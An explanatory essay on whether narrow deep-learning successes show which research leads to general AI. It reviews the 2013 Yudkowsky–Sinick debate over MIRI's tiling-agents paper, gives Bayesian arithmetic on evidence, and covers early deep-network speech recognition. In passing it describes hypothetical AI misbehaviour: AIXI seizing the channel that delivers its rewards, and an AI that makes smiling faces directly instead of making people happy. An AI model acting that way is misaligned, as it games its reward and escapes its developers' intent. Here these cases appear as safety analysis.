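# Whether narrow deep-learning successes show which research leads to general AI

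## Narrow tasks, general AI and what counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. Nobody had built one by the early 2010s, when neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising speech and, in 2012, at labelling photographs. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Some observers thought this line of research would lead to AGI. Others, including the more pessimistic side of a long online exchange in 2013, thought that such results showed little and that nobody could yet say which research would matter.

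AGI has no agreed definition. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 as a book title. The book's definition added the requirement that a system learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from human psychometrics. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both scoring zero on storing new long-term memories. *AI Must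 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, among those who suggest that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI.

Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. Someone who thinks it has arrived can look up which methods went into it, but anyone using a stricter definition still has to forecast which methods will work. No definition of this kind determines the methods in advance. Burnell and colleagues say that their own scheme concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so.

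A narrow task is a single well-defined task, such as labelling photographs or playing chess, on which people build and score a system. One practical sign of a narrow system, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), is that after a small change in context or specification, a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works well again. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind grading scheme that rates skill separately from breadth. The scheme classes the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. When the 2025 paper appeared, no general system had reached even the "competent" grade, which requires median skilled-adult performance across most tasks.

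### How a neural network learns a task

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. To label a photograph, a network takes in a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. (Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding.) The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs with different weights, and so on until the final layer produces a score for each possible label.

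At first the weights are random and the labels are nonsense. Training needs a measure of error: one number that is large when the network's scores are far from the right answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each weight takes a small step the other way. This is gradient descent:

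new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A toy network with a single weight of 3 multiplies its input by that weight. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the network outputs 6, so it is off by 4 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Another step brings it to about 2.1. Researchers train real networks in the same way, adjusting millions or billions of weights over enormous numbers of examples, and then score them on examples not used in training.

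Nobody specifies which features a neural network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image network, the early layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The same update rule can fit weights for speech if the training data are recordings and transcripts instead of photographs. The training procedure is therefore much more general than the networks it produces, since a network trained to label dogs cannot transcribe a phone call. This is why success on one narrow task can look like evidence about general AI.

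### What it means for research to bear on AGI

A research line is a body of work that shares a method and a set of problems. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, form one line. Logical agents, programs that choose actions by deduction from stored statements, form another.

A line of research is directly relevant to AGI if its methods become part of how AGI is built. It is indirectly relevant if its methods go unused but it helps AGI along by providing tools, hardware, money, people or experiments. For example, engineers developed graphics chips to draw video games, and neural-network researchers later found that the same chips did the arithmetic of training very fast. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists fast parallel chips, huge datasets taken from the Web and better training methods among the things that let networks known since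 the 1970s scale up to problems they had never managed. So the claim that computer-game graphics bears on AGI is plausibly true in the indirect sense and false in the direct one, and two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the claim because they use different senses of relevance.

Indirect effects can also be harmful, and overselling one line of research may set back neighbouring lines by several years. Expert systems, programs made of rules written by human specialists, drew heavy investment in the early 1980s and then failed to cope with situations outside their rules. The disappointment contributed to a collapse in AI's funding and reputation. Mitchell recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

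We can also learn more from a success about direct relevance than about indirect relevance, because people can be badly wrong about the direct claim. Almost any large, well-funded line of computing research will contribute to AGI somehow, if AGI comes, so the indirect claim is nearly certain from the start, and a new result can barely change our confidence in it.

Even the truth of the direct claim depends on how broadly the line of research is defined. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple learning machine demonstrated in 1958, is an example. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that it could solve only very limited kinds of problem. If the line includes only perceptrons of Rosenblatt's type, it ended badly. But Mitchell also calls the perceptron a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks, and every leading general-purpose system now builds on the line if it is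 defined as neural networks.

More recent bets also look better when they are defined more broadly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the best general-purpose models use the transformer, a neural network design with a mechanism for weighting the most relevant parts of its input. Researchers introduced it in 2017. Someone who in 2012 had named convolutional networks as the design of future general AI would have a weak claim to have been right. "Neural networks" would have been a far better bet. "Machine learning", which covers every method of building predictive models from data, would almost certainly have been right, but it would have given a student or a funder almost no help in choosing what to work on. Defining a line of research more broadly can only raise the probability that it matters, but it usually makes knowing that it matters less useful.

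The project AI Impacts ran into this problem when it collected arguments for pessimism around 2019. Its *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* takes "current methods" to mean known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", though AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not defined the phrase precisely. Reasonable people disagree about whether the transformer was a qualitatively new idea or an improvement to existing neural networks, and a 2013 forecast about that year's methods could be judged right or wrong depending on the answer.

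### Successes as evidence

Suppose the line and the sense of relevance are both fixed. How much should a narrow success raise confidence that the line leads to AGI? Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gave the hypothesis before the success, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the success if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

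Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a line of research a 5% chance of leading to AGI, which is odds of 1 to 19. They think it would succeed at a certain narrow task with probability 0.6 if it leads to AGI and 0.3 if it does not. If it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 19 and the probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, which is still low. Five such successes in unrelated domains, if they are independent, would multiply the original odds by 2^5 = 32. The odds would then be 32 to 19, and the probability about 63%. On these numbers, a sceptic who dismisses each success separately would greatly underestimate the probability.

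The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to settle, and even the likelihood ratio for a single success is contentious. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that chess skill means different things in people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have served for other things. A machine's makers can instead give it the skill through built-in knowledge or practically unlimited training data. If a dead-end method can produce the result about as easily as a promising one, the ratio is close to 1. With 0.58 in place of 0.3 in the example, a success raises the probability from 5% to only 5.2%.

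Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI. The press and companies hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 each as a first step or a step towards something much bigger. She calls this the "first-step fallacy", a term from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared it to crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. She adds that the names of tests make systems sound more capable than they are. A network can beat the human score on a reading-comprehension benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data, and the press then reports that computers read better than people.

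Chollet's argument is strong on whether a given program is intelligent, but it applies only in part to whether the program's method leads to AGI. A chess program can be entirely unintelligent and still use a method that works elsewhere. If its skill came from chess knowledge written in by hand, its success is little evidence of how the method would do on other tasks. If the skill came from data and computing time, and the method had no built-in knowledge of chess, then the method may learn other skills in the same way. The likelihood ratio of a success therefore depends a good deal on how much task-specific work went into it, which press coverage seldom reports.

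People can also err in the other direction, by dismissing every success. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who, whenever a computer learned to do something, said it was "not thinking". Chollet thinks her complaint that critics move the goalposts confuses the intelligence of the researchers with that of the system they built, and he may be right. But someone who answers every success that way has fixed the ratio at 1, so no run of results could change their mind.

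The rise from 9.5% to 63% depends mostly on assuming that the successes are independent, which rarely holds. Independence here means that, once we know whether the line leads to AGI, success in one domain tells us nothing more about the chance of success in the next. But the web data, parallel chips and training methods that Mitchell describes became available for speech recognition, translation, image recognition and game playing at about the same time. A method's success also attracts researchers and money, so more people try it on the next problem and fewer try its rivals. By the late 2010s, according to Chollet, deep learning had close to an intellectual monopoly in AI, so nearly any problem that got solved would be solved with deep learning.

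Suppose the first success has the same probabilities as before, but each later one has probability 0.9 if the line of research leads to AGI and 0.75 if it does not, because the data and chips that produced the first are now available to everyone. Each later success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. These probabilities are again invented.

| Successes so far | Probability if independent | Probability with shared causes |
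|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 15% |
| 5 | 63% | 18% |

In the extreme case, where one common cause guarantees all five or none, the five count as one and the probability stays at 9.5%.

Correlated successes like these can still be evidence for a method, though, depending on their common cause. If five domains advanced together because chips got cheaper, another method might have done as well with the same chips, so the successes are weak evidence for this one. If they advanced together because one procedure works on sound, pictures and text with hardly any change, the common cause is the method's generality, which is very close to the property in question. The successes alone don't show which explanation is right. To find out, we would need to compare rival methods using the same data and hardware, or apply the same method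 to a new domain with little adjustment.

Failures lower the probability that a line of research leads to AGI. In the example, a failure has probability 0.4 if the line leads to AGI and 0.7 if it does not, so each failure multiplies the odds by about 0.57. Five successes and five failures, all independent, leave the probability at 9.3%, slightly less than after one success alone. With seven failures instead of five, it drops below the initial 5%. But failures seldom make the news. Suppose researchers try a line that does not lead to AGI on forty tasks. At a success rate of 0.3, they should expect twelve successes. A reader would almost certainly hear of five successes whether or not the line leads to AGI, so the five headlines provide almost no evidence to someone who does not know about the forty attempts.

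Some failures did get publicity because someone had promised success. Mitchell notes that several car makers said they would bring self-driving cars to market in 2020, but the cars did not arrive that year. AI Impacts' list includes decades-old tasks that were still unsolved, such as skilful manipulation with a robot arm and open-ended question answering. The second example now looks out of date, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems that answer PhD-level science questions as well as subject experts do. A failure often means only that a line of research has not succeeded yet, so anyone who counts failures against it has to say by when it was supposed to succeed.

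Each historical case therefore needs two judgments, one of what the success showed at the time to people who knew the method and the state of the field, and one of what it shows now that we know which methods went into later systems. The second is less reliable in one respect, because anyone who knows which method succeeded can adjust the criteria to include it. For the perceptron, the two judgments are opposite. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to lead to a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Nothing in the demonstration supported that. Nearly seventy years later, systems descended from the perceptron can talk, write and, to some extent, see, but this doesn't mean the Navy had good grounds for its forecast in 1958.

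## The 2013 dispute over whether AI research was approaching general AI

In June 2013, a comment thread about a mathematics paper grew into an argument over whether sixty years of AI research had brought AGI any closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had posted a draft of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that aimed to solve the theoretical problems of safe AI before anyone built AGI. His main critic was Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who was then doing some work for MIRI on how accurate past predictions had been. Sinick claimed no direct knowledge of AI and relied largely on what people in the field had told him.

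### What the paper was for

An AI that rewrites its own code might damage its goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to describe an agent that would approve successors very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The agent and its successor may be one AI before and after a rewrite. *seeking collaborators*, a later appeal for help with the same problem, calls them the predecessor and the successor.

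Suppose the predecessor acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that an act will achieve its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future acts one by one, because the successor will meet situations and find proofs that the predecessor has not thought of. So it needs a general guarantee, for every act b:

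if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to proving this guarantee. If T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can prove a statement of the form "if T proves P, then P" only when it can also prove P. If T could prove the guarantee for every act, it could therefore prove that every act achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones. One workaround is to give the successor weaker axioms, whose reliability T can prove. But the successor's successor then needs even weaker axioms, so the agents lose reasoning power with each generation.

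Yudkowsky and Herreshoff demonstrated technical ways round this obstacle for agents that reason by proof. They left the main problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. (In a later discussion of *seeking collaborators*, one participant reports losing interest in the approach through Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results look strong enough.)

They started with proofs because small risks add up. If an agent revises itself a billion times, and each revision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that it keeps them is about e^−1000, which is practically zero. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, however often the agent uses them, so proving each revision safe would not add a new risk at each step.

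Yudkowsky did not think a real AI would look like the agents in the paper, and he did not claim that Löb's theorem would stop anyone from building AGI. He compared the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is very far from Deep Blue, but someone who can't give it does not understand what a chess program has to compute. The comparison works if real AGI would do a version of what the paper's agents do with less computing power, as Deep Blue does with perfect chess, but not if AGI does something else entirely. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't be certain which was true, so the paper's worth depended on what AGI would look like, which Sinick thought nobody knew.

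### Ten billion possible designs

Sinick's many-designs claim was that there were so many unrelated ways to build an AI that safety work on any one of them would probably never apply. He asked why the paper's agents were a better model of a self-improving AI than the Chinese economy, which improves itself and, in a sense, has the goal of raising GDP. He asked the same about a chess program that adjusts its rules for judging positions according to which rules win more games. To justify the research, he said, its defenders had to argue that their model was not just one of, for example, 10^10 models that were about equally likely to become real.

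Taken literally, the figure would make almost any evidence useless. If ten billion designs are equally likely, each starts with odds of about 1 to 10^10. If each narrow success doubles the odds, as in the earlier example, it takes thirty independent successes to raise a design's probability to about 10%. Sinick himself did not treat all designs as about equally likely. His best guess was that the first AGI would resemble a human mind, with many interacting specialised modules and no mathematically defined goal, since humans are the only general intelligence we know of. He had little confidence in this guess but found it much more plausible than the paper's model.

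Yudkowsky dismissed humans as a model for general AI, answering that some of the first attempts at flying machines had feathers and beaks and did not work very well. The analogy is a fair warning against copying surface features, but aeroplanes do have wings, so it doesn't show that the only working example of general intelligence is useless as a guide.

His main reply to the many-designs claim was that if the number of possible designs made work on one design worthless, all past AI research would be worthless too, since every program is one of an enormous number that somebody could have written. Programmers don't start from nothing each time, because the ideas behind one program carry over to others. He wrote that research is not a matter of guessing "the one true password", with nothing counting as progress until someone guesses it.

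A toy calculation supports him. Suppose a design consists of ten choices with ten options each, and all 10^10 possible designs are equally likely. A result that applies to only one complete design has one chance in ten billion of mattering. A result about one option for one choice applies to a billion designs, so it has one chance in ten. We can therefore infer very little about the value of research from the number of complete designs unless we also know how many of them share the feature being studied.

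Sinick answered with an analogy to the history of bridges. The first bridge engineers faced trillions of combinations of materials and features, most of which would not have worked. They did not have to try them all, because finding that a material was too weak for any bridge ruled out every combination that used it. He expected AGI to develop the same way, with experiments narrowing the search until people could see what the first AGI would be like, which would make safety research much more feasible. He thought the search space was too large to think about usefully without experiments, and he cited general relativity as one of the very few successful theories that people had created without much empirical work.

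The bridge example actually concedes Yudkowsky's point that results can hold across designs. What remains of Sinick's objection is a claim about how people obtain such results, and here I think the paper was more exposed. — 

Checking that a proof is valid does not tell mathematicians whether future AIs will choose their successors by proof, and nobody in 2013 could run an experiment to find out.

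Yudkowsky's best answer was the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but he said that it had let people like him state its flaws formally, such as the possibility that it would seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards. He wanted the tiling paper to be useful in the same way, and said that it would be worth the effort if it led to a list of five key properties its agents lacked. This benefit is real and doesn't require guessing the design of AGI, but it is a benefit to the theory of ideal agents. Sinick was asking whether that theory would ever apply to the AI that people built.

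### How much sixty years had achieved

When Yudkowsky asked whether Sinick thought AI had made no progress, Sinick said it clearly had, and listed chess programs, search auto-complete, automated translation, driverless cars and speech recognition. But his impression was that this progress had made only "a small dent" in the problem of general intelligence. He also doubted that any existing research programme had a reasonable chance of producing AGI (the no-contender claim).

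His evidence was mostly what other people had told him. Three machine learning graduate students at different elite universities had given him this impression, as had Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT. Very few of the scientists he knew believed that a promising AGI programme existed, and most of those who did were connected with MIRI. He admitted that few of his acquaintances were experts in the subject, but he thought some of them would have heard about a promising programme if there were one.

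The views of four informed people are some evidence. The argument from silence is weaker, because news that a programme is promising spreads only after enough people have recognised that it is. An early programme may be unknown outside its field whether it later succeeds or fails, so not having heard of one is little evidence that it will fail.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the graduate students, then joined the thread. He studied computer science at Stanford and thought "zero progress" was too strong. But he said most machine-learning research was neither relevant to AGI nor trying to be, and he believed Sinick and Yudkowsky both agreed. Yudkowsky did agree, but added that a tiny fraction of relevant papers would be enough. If one paper in a thousand matters and the field publishes ten thousand, ten of them are important. So the typical paper can't show whether the field is approaching AGI.

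Sinick asked which papers counted, and said the question wasn't rhetorical. The replies to that comment addressed a different point. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky cited Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* as obviously important conceptual progress. The book is about Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which others. These networks make it practical to reason about many uncertain things at once. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables needs 2^30 − 1 entries, or more than a billion. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240.

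This is strong evidence against the view that researchers had learned nothing about reasoning since 1955, but much weaker evidence against the no-contender claim. Researchers can learn much more about uncertainty while every programme for building AGI remains unlikely to succeed, and Yudkowsky did not argue that Bayesian networks would develop into AGI.

Another commenter defended narrow research more directly, writing that relatively narrow progress on learning was likely to be relevant to AGI, though perhaps not much more so than progress in optimisation, learning theory, type theory or a dozen other fields. The commenter found it implausible that machine learning was not bringing AGI closer in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes. This position is sensible but gives little help to anyone choosing between those fields. On that practical question, the commenter was closer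 to Sinick than their disagreement suggests.

### Whether the algorithms were general

Sinick thought AI research had made little progress toward general AI because, as far as he could tell, impressive computer performances relied on brute-force computation and on algorithms that people had designed for one task. He asked whether the first AGI could plausibly come from filling in the details of current research programmes in neural networks or statistical inference, and offered two analogies to explain his doubt.

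Sinick's computing analogy concerned NP-complete problems, such as planning a delivery route below a given length. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a solution. Sinick said that researchers had found fast algorithms that nearly always solve a particular NP-complete problem, or come close to the best answer, but that these algorithms did not carry over to other problems. He suspected that narrow AI methods were similarly limited, while humans had, in some vague sense, a method that worked across tasks.

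Several commenters objected that a programmer can translate any NP problem into a standard logic problem called SAT and give it to an off-the-shelf solver. The translation preserves exact solutions but may not preserve approximate ones, and success on most cases of one problem doesn't guarantee success on another. The commenter JoshuaZ gave an example in which the input is a string of zeros and ones. If the string begins with a certain number of zeros followed by a one, the rest is a hard logic problem. Otherwise, the task is only to determine whether the number of ones is odd. For strings of 100 digits, the opening is ten zeros and a one, so only one string in 2^11 = 2,048 is hard. An algorithm could solve more than 99.9% of cases and still be useless for logic, so Sinick's premise was partly right.

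But he had also overlooked an important general method. A commenter pointed out that a single algorithm gives the best known guarantee for all constraint satisfaction problems with local constraints. These problems involve choosing values for many variables while breaking as few rules as possible, such as colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. The algorithm replaces each definite choice with a vector, solves the resulting easier problem (a semidefinite program), and rounds the vectors back to definite choices. One rounding scheme works for the whole class, and it is the best possible if the unproved unique games conjecture is true. Sinick had wondered whether this "single algorithm" was just a bundle of all the existing ones, and the commenter said it was not.

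The commenter had anticipated the objection that constraint satisfaction is only another narrow task, and said that anyone who classifies problems that way can go on doing so "all the way up to human intelligence and beyond". The correction refutes the idea that every problem needs its own algorithm. It is weaker evidence about AI, because mathematicians designed this scheme for a class of problems they could define precisely, and nobody can define the class of things a person can do in the same way.

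Steinhardt's answer bore more directly on machine learning. A colleague in his office was building a program to interpret the meaning of sentences, though he had never taken a linguistics class. The colleague was following people who did know linguistics, and his methods were fairly general but still needed tuning for the task. Steinhardt agreed that few systems worked across several domains. He thought this might be a symptom of other difficulties, such as handling causes that do not appear directly in the data, rather than a fundamental limit. This is only one anecdote, but it concerns how much task-specific work a success required, which is the right quantity to consider.

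Sinick's other analogy came from pure mathematics. A general AI should be able to prove the Weil conjectures, the classification of finite simple groups, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem and thousands of other results. Current AI research seemed to him like proving these theorems one at a time. Work on one might uncover structures that helped indirectly with another, but only slightly, and he thought creating an algorithm that could prove them all was a very different undertaking.

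The analogy was already doubtful as a description of neural networks in 2013, regardless of the proofs that language models write today. A trained network is like one proof, but the procedure that trained it is far more general and closer to a method for finding proofs. Sinick's analogy fits hand-built programs such as Deep Blue much better. To know whether it fitted the new neural networks, he needed to know how much of their method carried over between tasks, and nobody in the exchange told him.

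### Aaronson's view and his timeline

Sinick gave Aaronson's opinion a fair amount of weight. Aaronson had written that the uncertainties about safe AI were so great that nobody could say whether present research would make a catastrophe more likely, less likely, or neither. He advised people to give money to MIRI, under its earlier name, only if they wanted to support its tangible activities, such as its conference and Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. He did not object to the idea of thinking machines. If the brain is a kind of computer, he wrote, those who expect machines to copy its program are the scientific conservatives, though their predicted dates might be wildly wrong.

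One respondent found it strange to assume that research is as likely to do harm as good, since nobody thinks that work on P versus NP, a major open problem about the difficulty of computation, is as likely to reduce our understanding as to increase it. This is right about understanding, but Aaronson was talking about the chance of a catastrophe, and better understanding can help careless AI builders as well as careful ones.

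A commenter who had published a forecast of AI's arrival asked Aaronson whether his pessimism about research depended on when he expected AI to arrive. Aaronson, who thought AI was probably centuries away, answered that his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different if he gave significant weight to its arriving in something like a few decades.

So Aaronson's testimony supported Sinick less than it seemed to. Aaronson doubted present research mostly because he had a long timeline, and Sinick did not rely on a long timeline. Sinick largely accepted an argument about timelines by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, because he expected research to speed up greatly in the coming years. He therefore needed a separate argument that the direction of research was unknowable.

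### The disagreement they agreed on

Yudkowsky eventually proposed a summary of Sinick's position: Sinick thought MIRI's work had little value because AI in general had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years, but he saw nothing else particularly wrong with what MIRI was doing and would think differently if AI were making progress. Sinick said this was close but made an important change, replacing "no progress" with not enough progress for any known research programme to have a reasonable chance of success. He was also highly confident of the unforeseeability claim, that some recent advances in narrow AI would contribute to AGI, directly or indirectly, if anyone ever built it, "just not necessarily in a foreseeable way". He said he would have to re-evaluate his position entirely if he learned that there had been much more progress than he thought.

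The amended position is consistent and far more defensible than "no progress". If a hundred lines of research each have a 1% chance of supplying the method of AGI, and exactly one will succeed, then no line is a strong contender, yet one of them is certain to matter. A result that is ten times as likely if a given line is the right one as if it is not would raise that line's chance from 1% to about 9%. The line would still be unlikely to succeed, but a funder would have an excellent reason to prefer it to the others. Foreseeability is therefore a matter of degree, and the claim that the right line could not be foreseen needs the further premise that no such result had yet appeared.

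Neither side tested that premise against neural networks, the best candidate. Nobody cited their 2012 success at labelling photographs, or asked which method had produced the gains in speech recognition that Sinick had listed. When Sinick asked elsewhere why safety researchers should study mathematical logic instead of game theory, solid-state physics or neural networks, the person who replied discussed game theory and solid-state physics but offered "no comment on neural networks". Yudkowsky mentioned neural networks only while dismissing popular books that praised their "wonderful chaos". The closest anyone came to testing the premise was one commenter's hypothetical remark that people ignorant of proof and probability might still build deep belief nets, an early type of deep network, by trial and error. The commenter was arguing that theory would help people reason about such systems once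 they became very powerful.

### Proof or statistics

The argument continued in person on 27 October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, approved by all five, and an edited transcript of the conversation.

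Steinhardt held that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. In the June thread he had already suggested a way to get a lasting guarantee without proofs of the kind in the tiling paper. Let X be a measure of an AI's quality, between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose the AI acts so that the expected future value of X is never lower than its present value. Because X never exceeds 1, its expected value can't be greater than the probability that it is above zero:

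present X ≤ expected future X ≤ probability that future X is above 0

An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many steps it takes. Mathematicians call this kind of process a submartingale. Benja Fallenstein, the commenter who worked out the details, objected that it restated the aim without explaining how to achieve it. Steinhardt still thought the restatement was useful because it suggested rules, such as accepting a risk only when the AI expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. He didn't have a working method either, but he had shown that the goal of long-term safety could be stated in terms other than logic.

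In October, Yudkowsky objected to relying on statistics when the context changes. If a machine draws balls at random from the same barrel and 1,000 draws go well, he would trust the next draw. But he argued that an AI that becomes far more intelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that makes people happy as long as that is its only way to make them smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Its 10,000 earlier results were good, but the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

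Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Steinhardt said the world changes constantly, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that this protects an AI's beliefs much better than its goals, because a false belief leads to failed predictions, which the system can notice, whereas nothing in the world contradicts a wrong goal. His answer seems right, but it shows only that test results may not guarantee good behaviour. It doesn't show that proofs could do better when nobody can describe a system's workings precisely enough to prove anything about it.

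The two sides disagreed less about logic than they appeared to in the June thread. Yudkowsky said that first-order logic, the formal language of the tiling paper, was a bad fit for the outside world. He wanted proofs about how the AI reasons and rewrites itself, while its beliefs about the world would remain probabilistic. Steinhardt objected to relying entirely on formal theorem-proving.

Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI, the organisation Sinick was criticising, thought the research that would lead to AGI was roughly foreseeable. He said the easiest and fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". This made MIRI's own work harder to defend, because he added that an AI designed for safety from the start would have a very different architecture, and Yudkowsky thought that one probably couldn't add safety to such a kluge afterwards. The value of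 MIRI's research then depended on somebody choosing the slower route.

Karnofsky, like Sinick in June, favoured waiting. He thought that if the difficult problems of safe AI turned out to matter, people would solve many of them best later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that development might be too fast by then to leave time for the work. Waiting would give researchers better information about the design of AGI but less time to use it, and neither of them had a way to measure that trade-off.

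Amodei also raised a case much closer to what neural-network researchers were doing. He supposed that somebody, probably Google, would build a system that could see about as well as the human visual cortex, maybe within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky asked whether it would work the way the brain does. He found it very plausible that most of the cortex runs roughly the same procedure. If so, a machine that had learned to see by that procedure would probably generalise to many other things, but there would be much less reason to expect this of a machine that used some other method. Amodei replied that in practice nobody would know how close the method was to the brain's until they tried it on other tasks.

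## Image and speech recognition, 2009 to 2014

By October 2013, when Amodei made this point, researchers had spent about four years trying deep networks on one perceptual task after another, starting with speech.

### Replacing one part of a speech recogniser

A typical speech recogniser of the 2000s cut the sound into short frames and described each frame with a few dozen numbers. A hidden Markov model represented each word as a chain of states, where a state might be the middle of the "a" in "cat", and gave the probability of moving from one state to the next. An acoustic model scored how well each frame fitted each state, and a language model scored how likely each sequence of words was. The recogniser then searched for the words with the best combined score.

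The standard acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the frames in a state by adding up many bell-shaped curves. With enough curves it can fit any pattern, but it may need an enormous number. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) compared the problem to describing points close to the surface of a sphere, which takes one short equation but many bell curves. They expected speech to be similar, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things.

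Their paper gave the shared views of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The groups put a deep network in place of the Gaussian mixture and left most of the recogniser alone. The network takes in a frame with its neighbours, often 11 frames in all, and outputs a probability for each of several hundred or several thousand states. The Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule supplies it, up to a constant that is the same for every state:

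score of state = probability of state given sound ÷ overall frequency of state

The network might give one state a probability of 0.2 and another 0.1, when the first makes up 4% of all speech and the second 1%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of speech gives scores of 5 and 10, so the sound fits the second state better.

The first successes, from 2009, were on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. A deep network beat the best published result, but at about the same time another team achieved a similar improvement by refining the older approach. TIMIT alone was therefore weak evidence for deep networks, and the larger tasks were more informative. The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong, or of whole sentences for Bing.

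| Task | Hours of training speech | Older model | Deep network | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with much more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The network performed better in every comparison, though the gain on broadcast news was modest. On Switchboard, it matched an older system that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and combined the results of several passes.

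The Switchboard experiments also compared networks of different depths trained on the same data, which few success stories do. On a second set of test recordings, the older model got 23.6% of words wrong. A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) got 22.4% wrong, and one with seven hidden layers got 17.1% wrong. Both networks had about 45 million weights, and all three systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech. More data and faster chips can't explain the difference between 22.4% and 17.1%, so the extra layers must account for much of it. Faster chips did help make the experiment possible. When researchers tried single-layer networks on speech two decades earlier, neither the hardware nor the training methods could handle many layers and a lot of data.

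Deep networks seemed to need less specialist knowledge of speech than older models did. For Switchboard, the researchers reused the training recipe from Bing voice search unaltered, although Switchboard had over ten times as much data and a different kind of speech. Processing steps that specialists had devised for the older models helped deep networks less than shallow ones, presumably because the lower layers learned to do something similar. On TIMIT, networks did better when the sound they received had been processed less.

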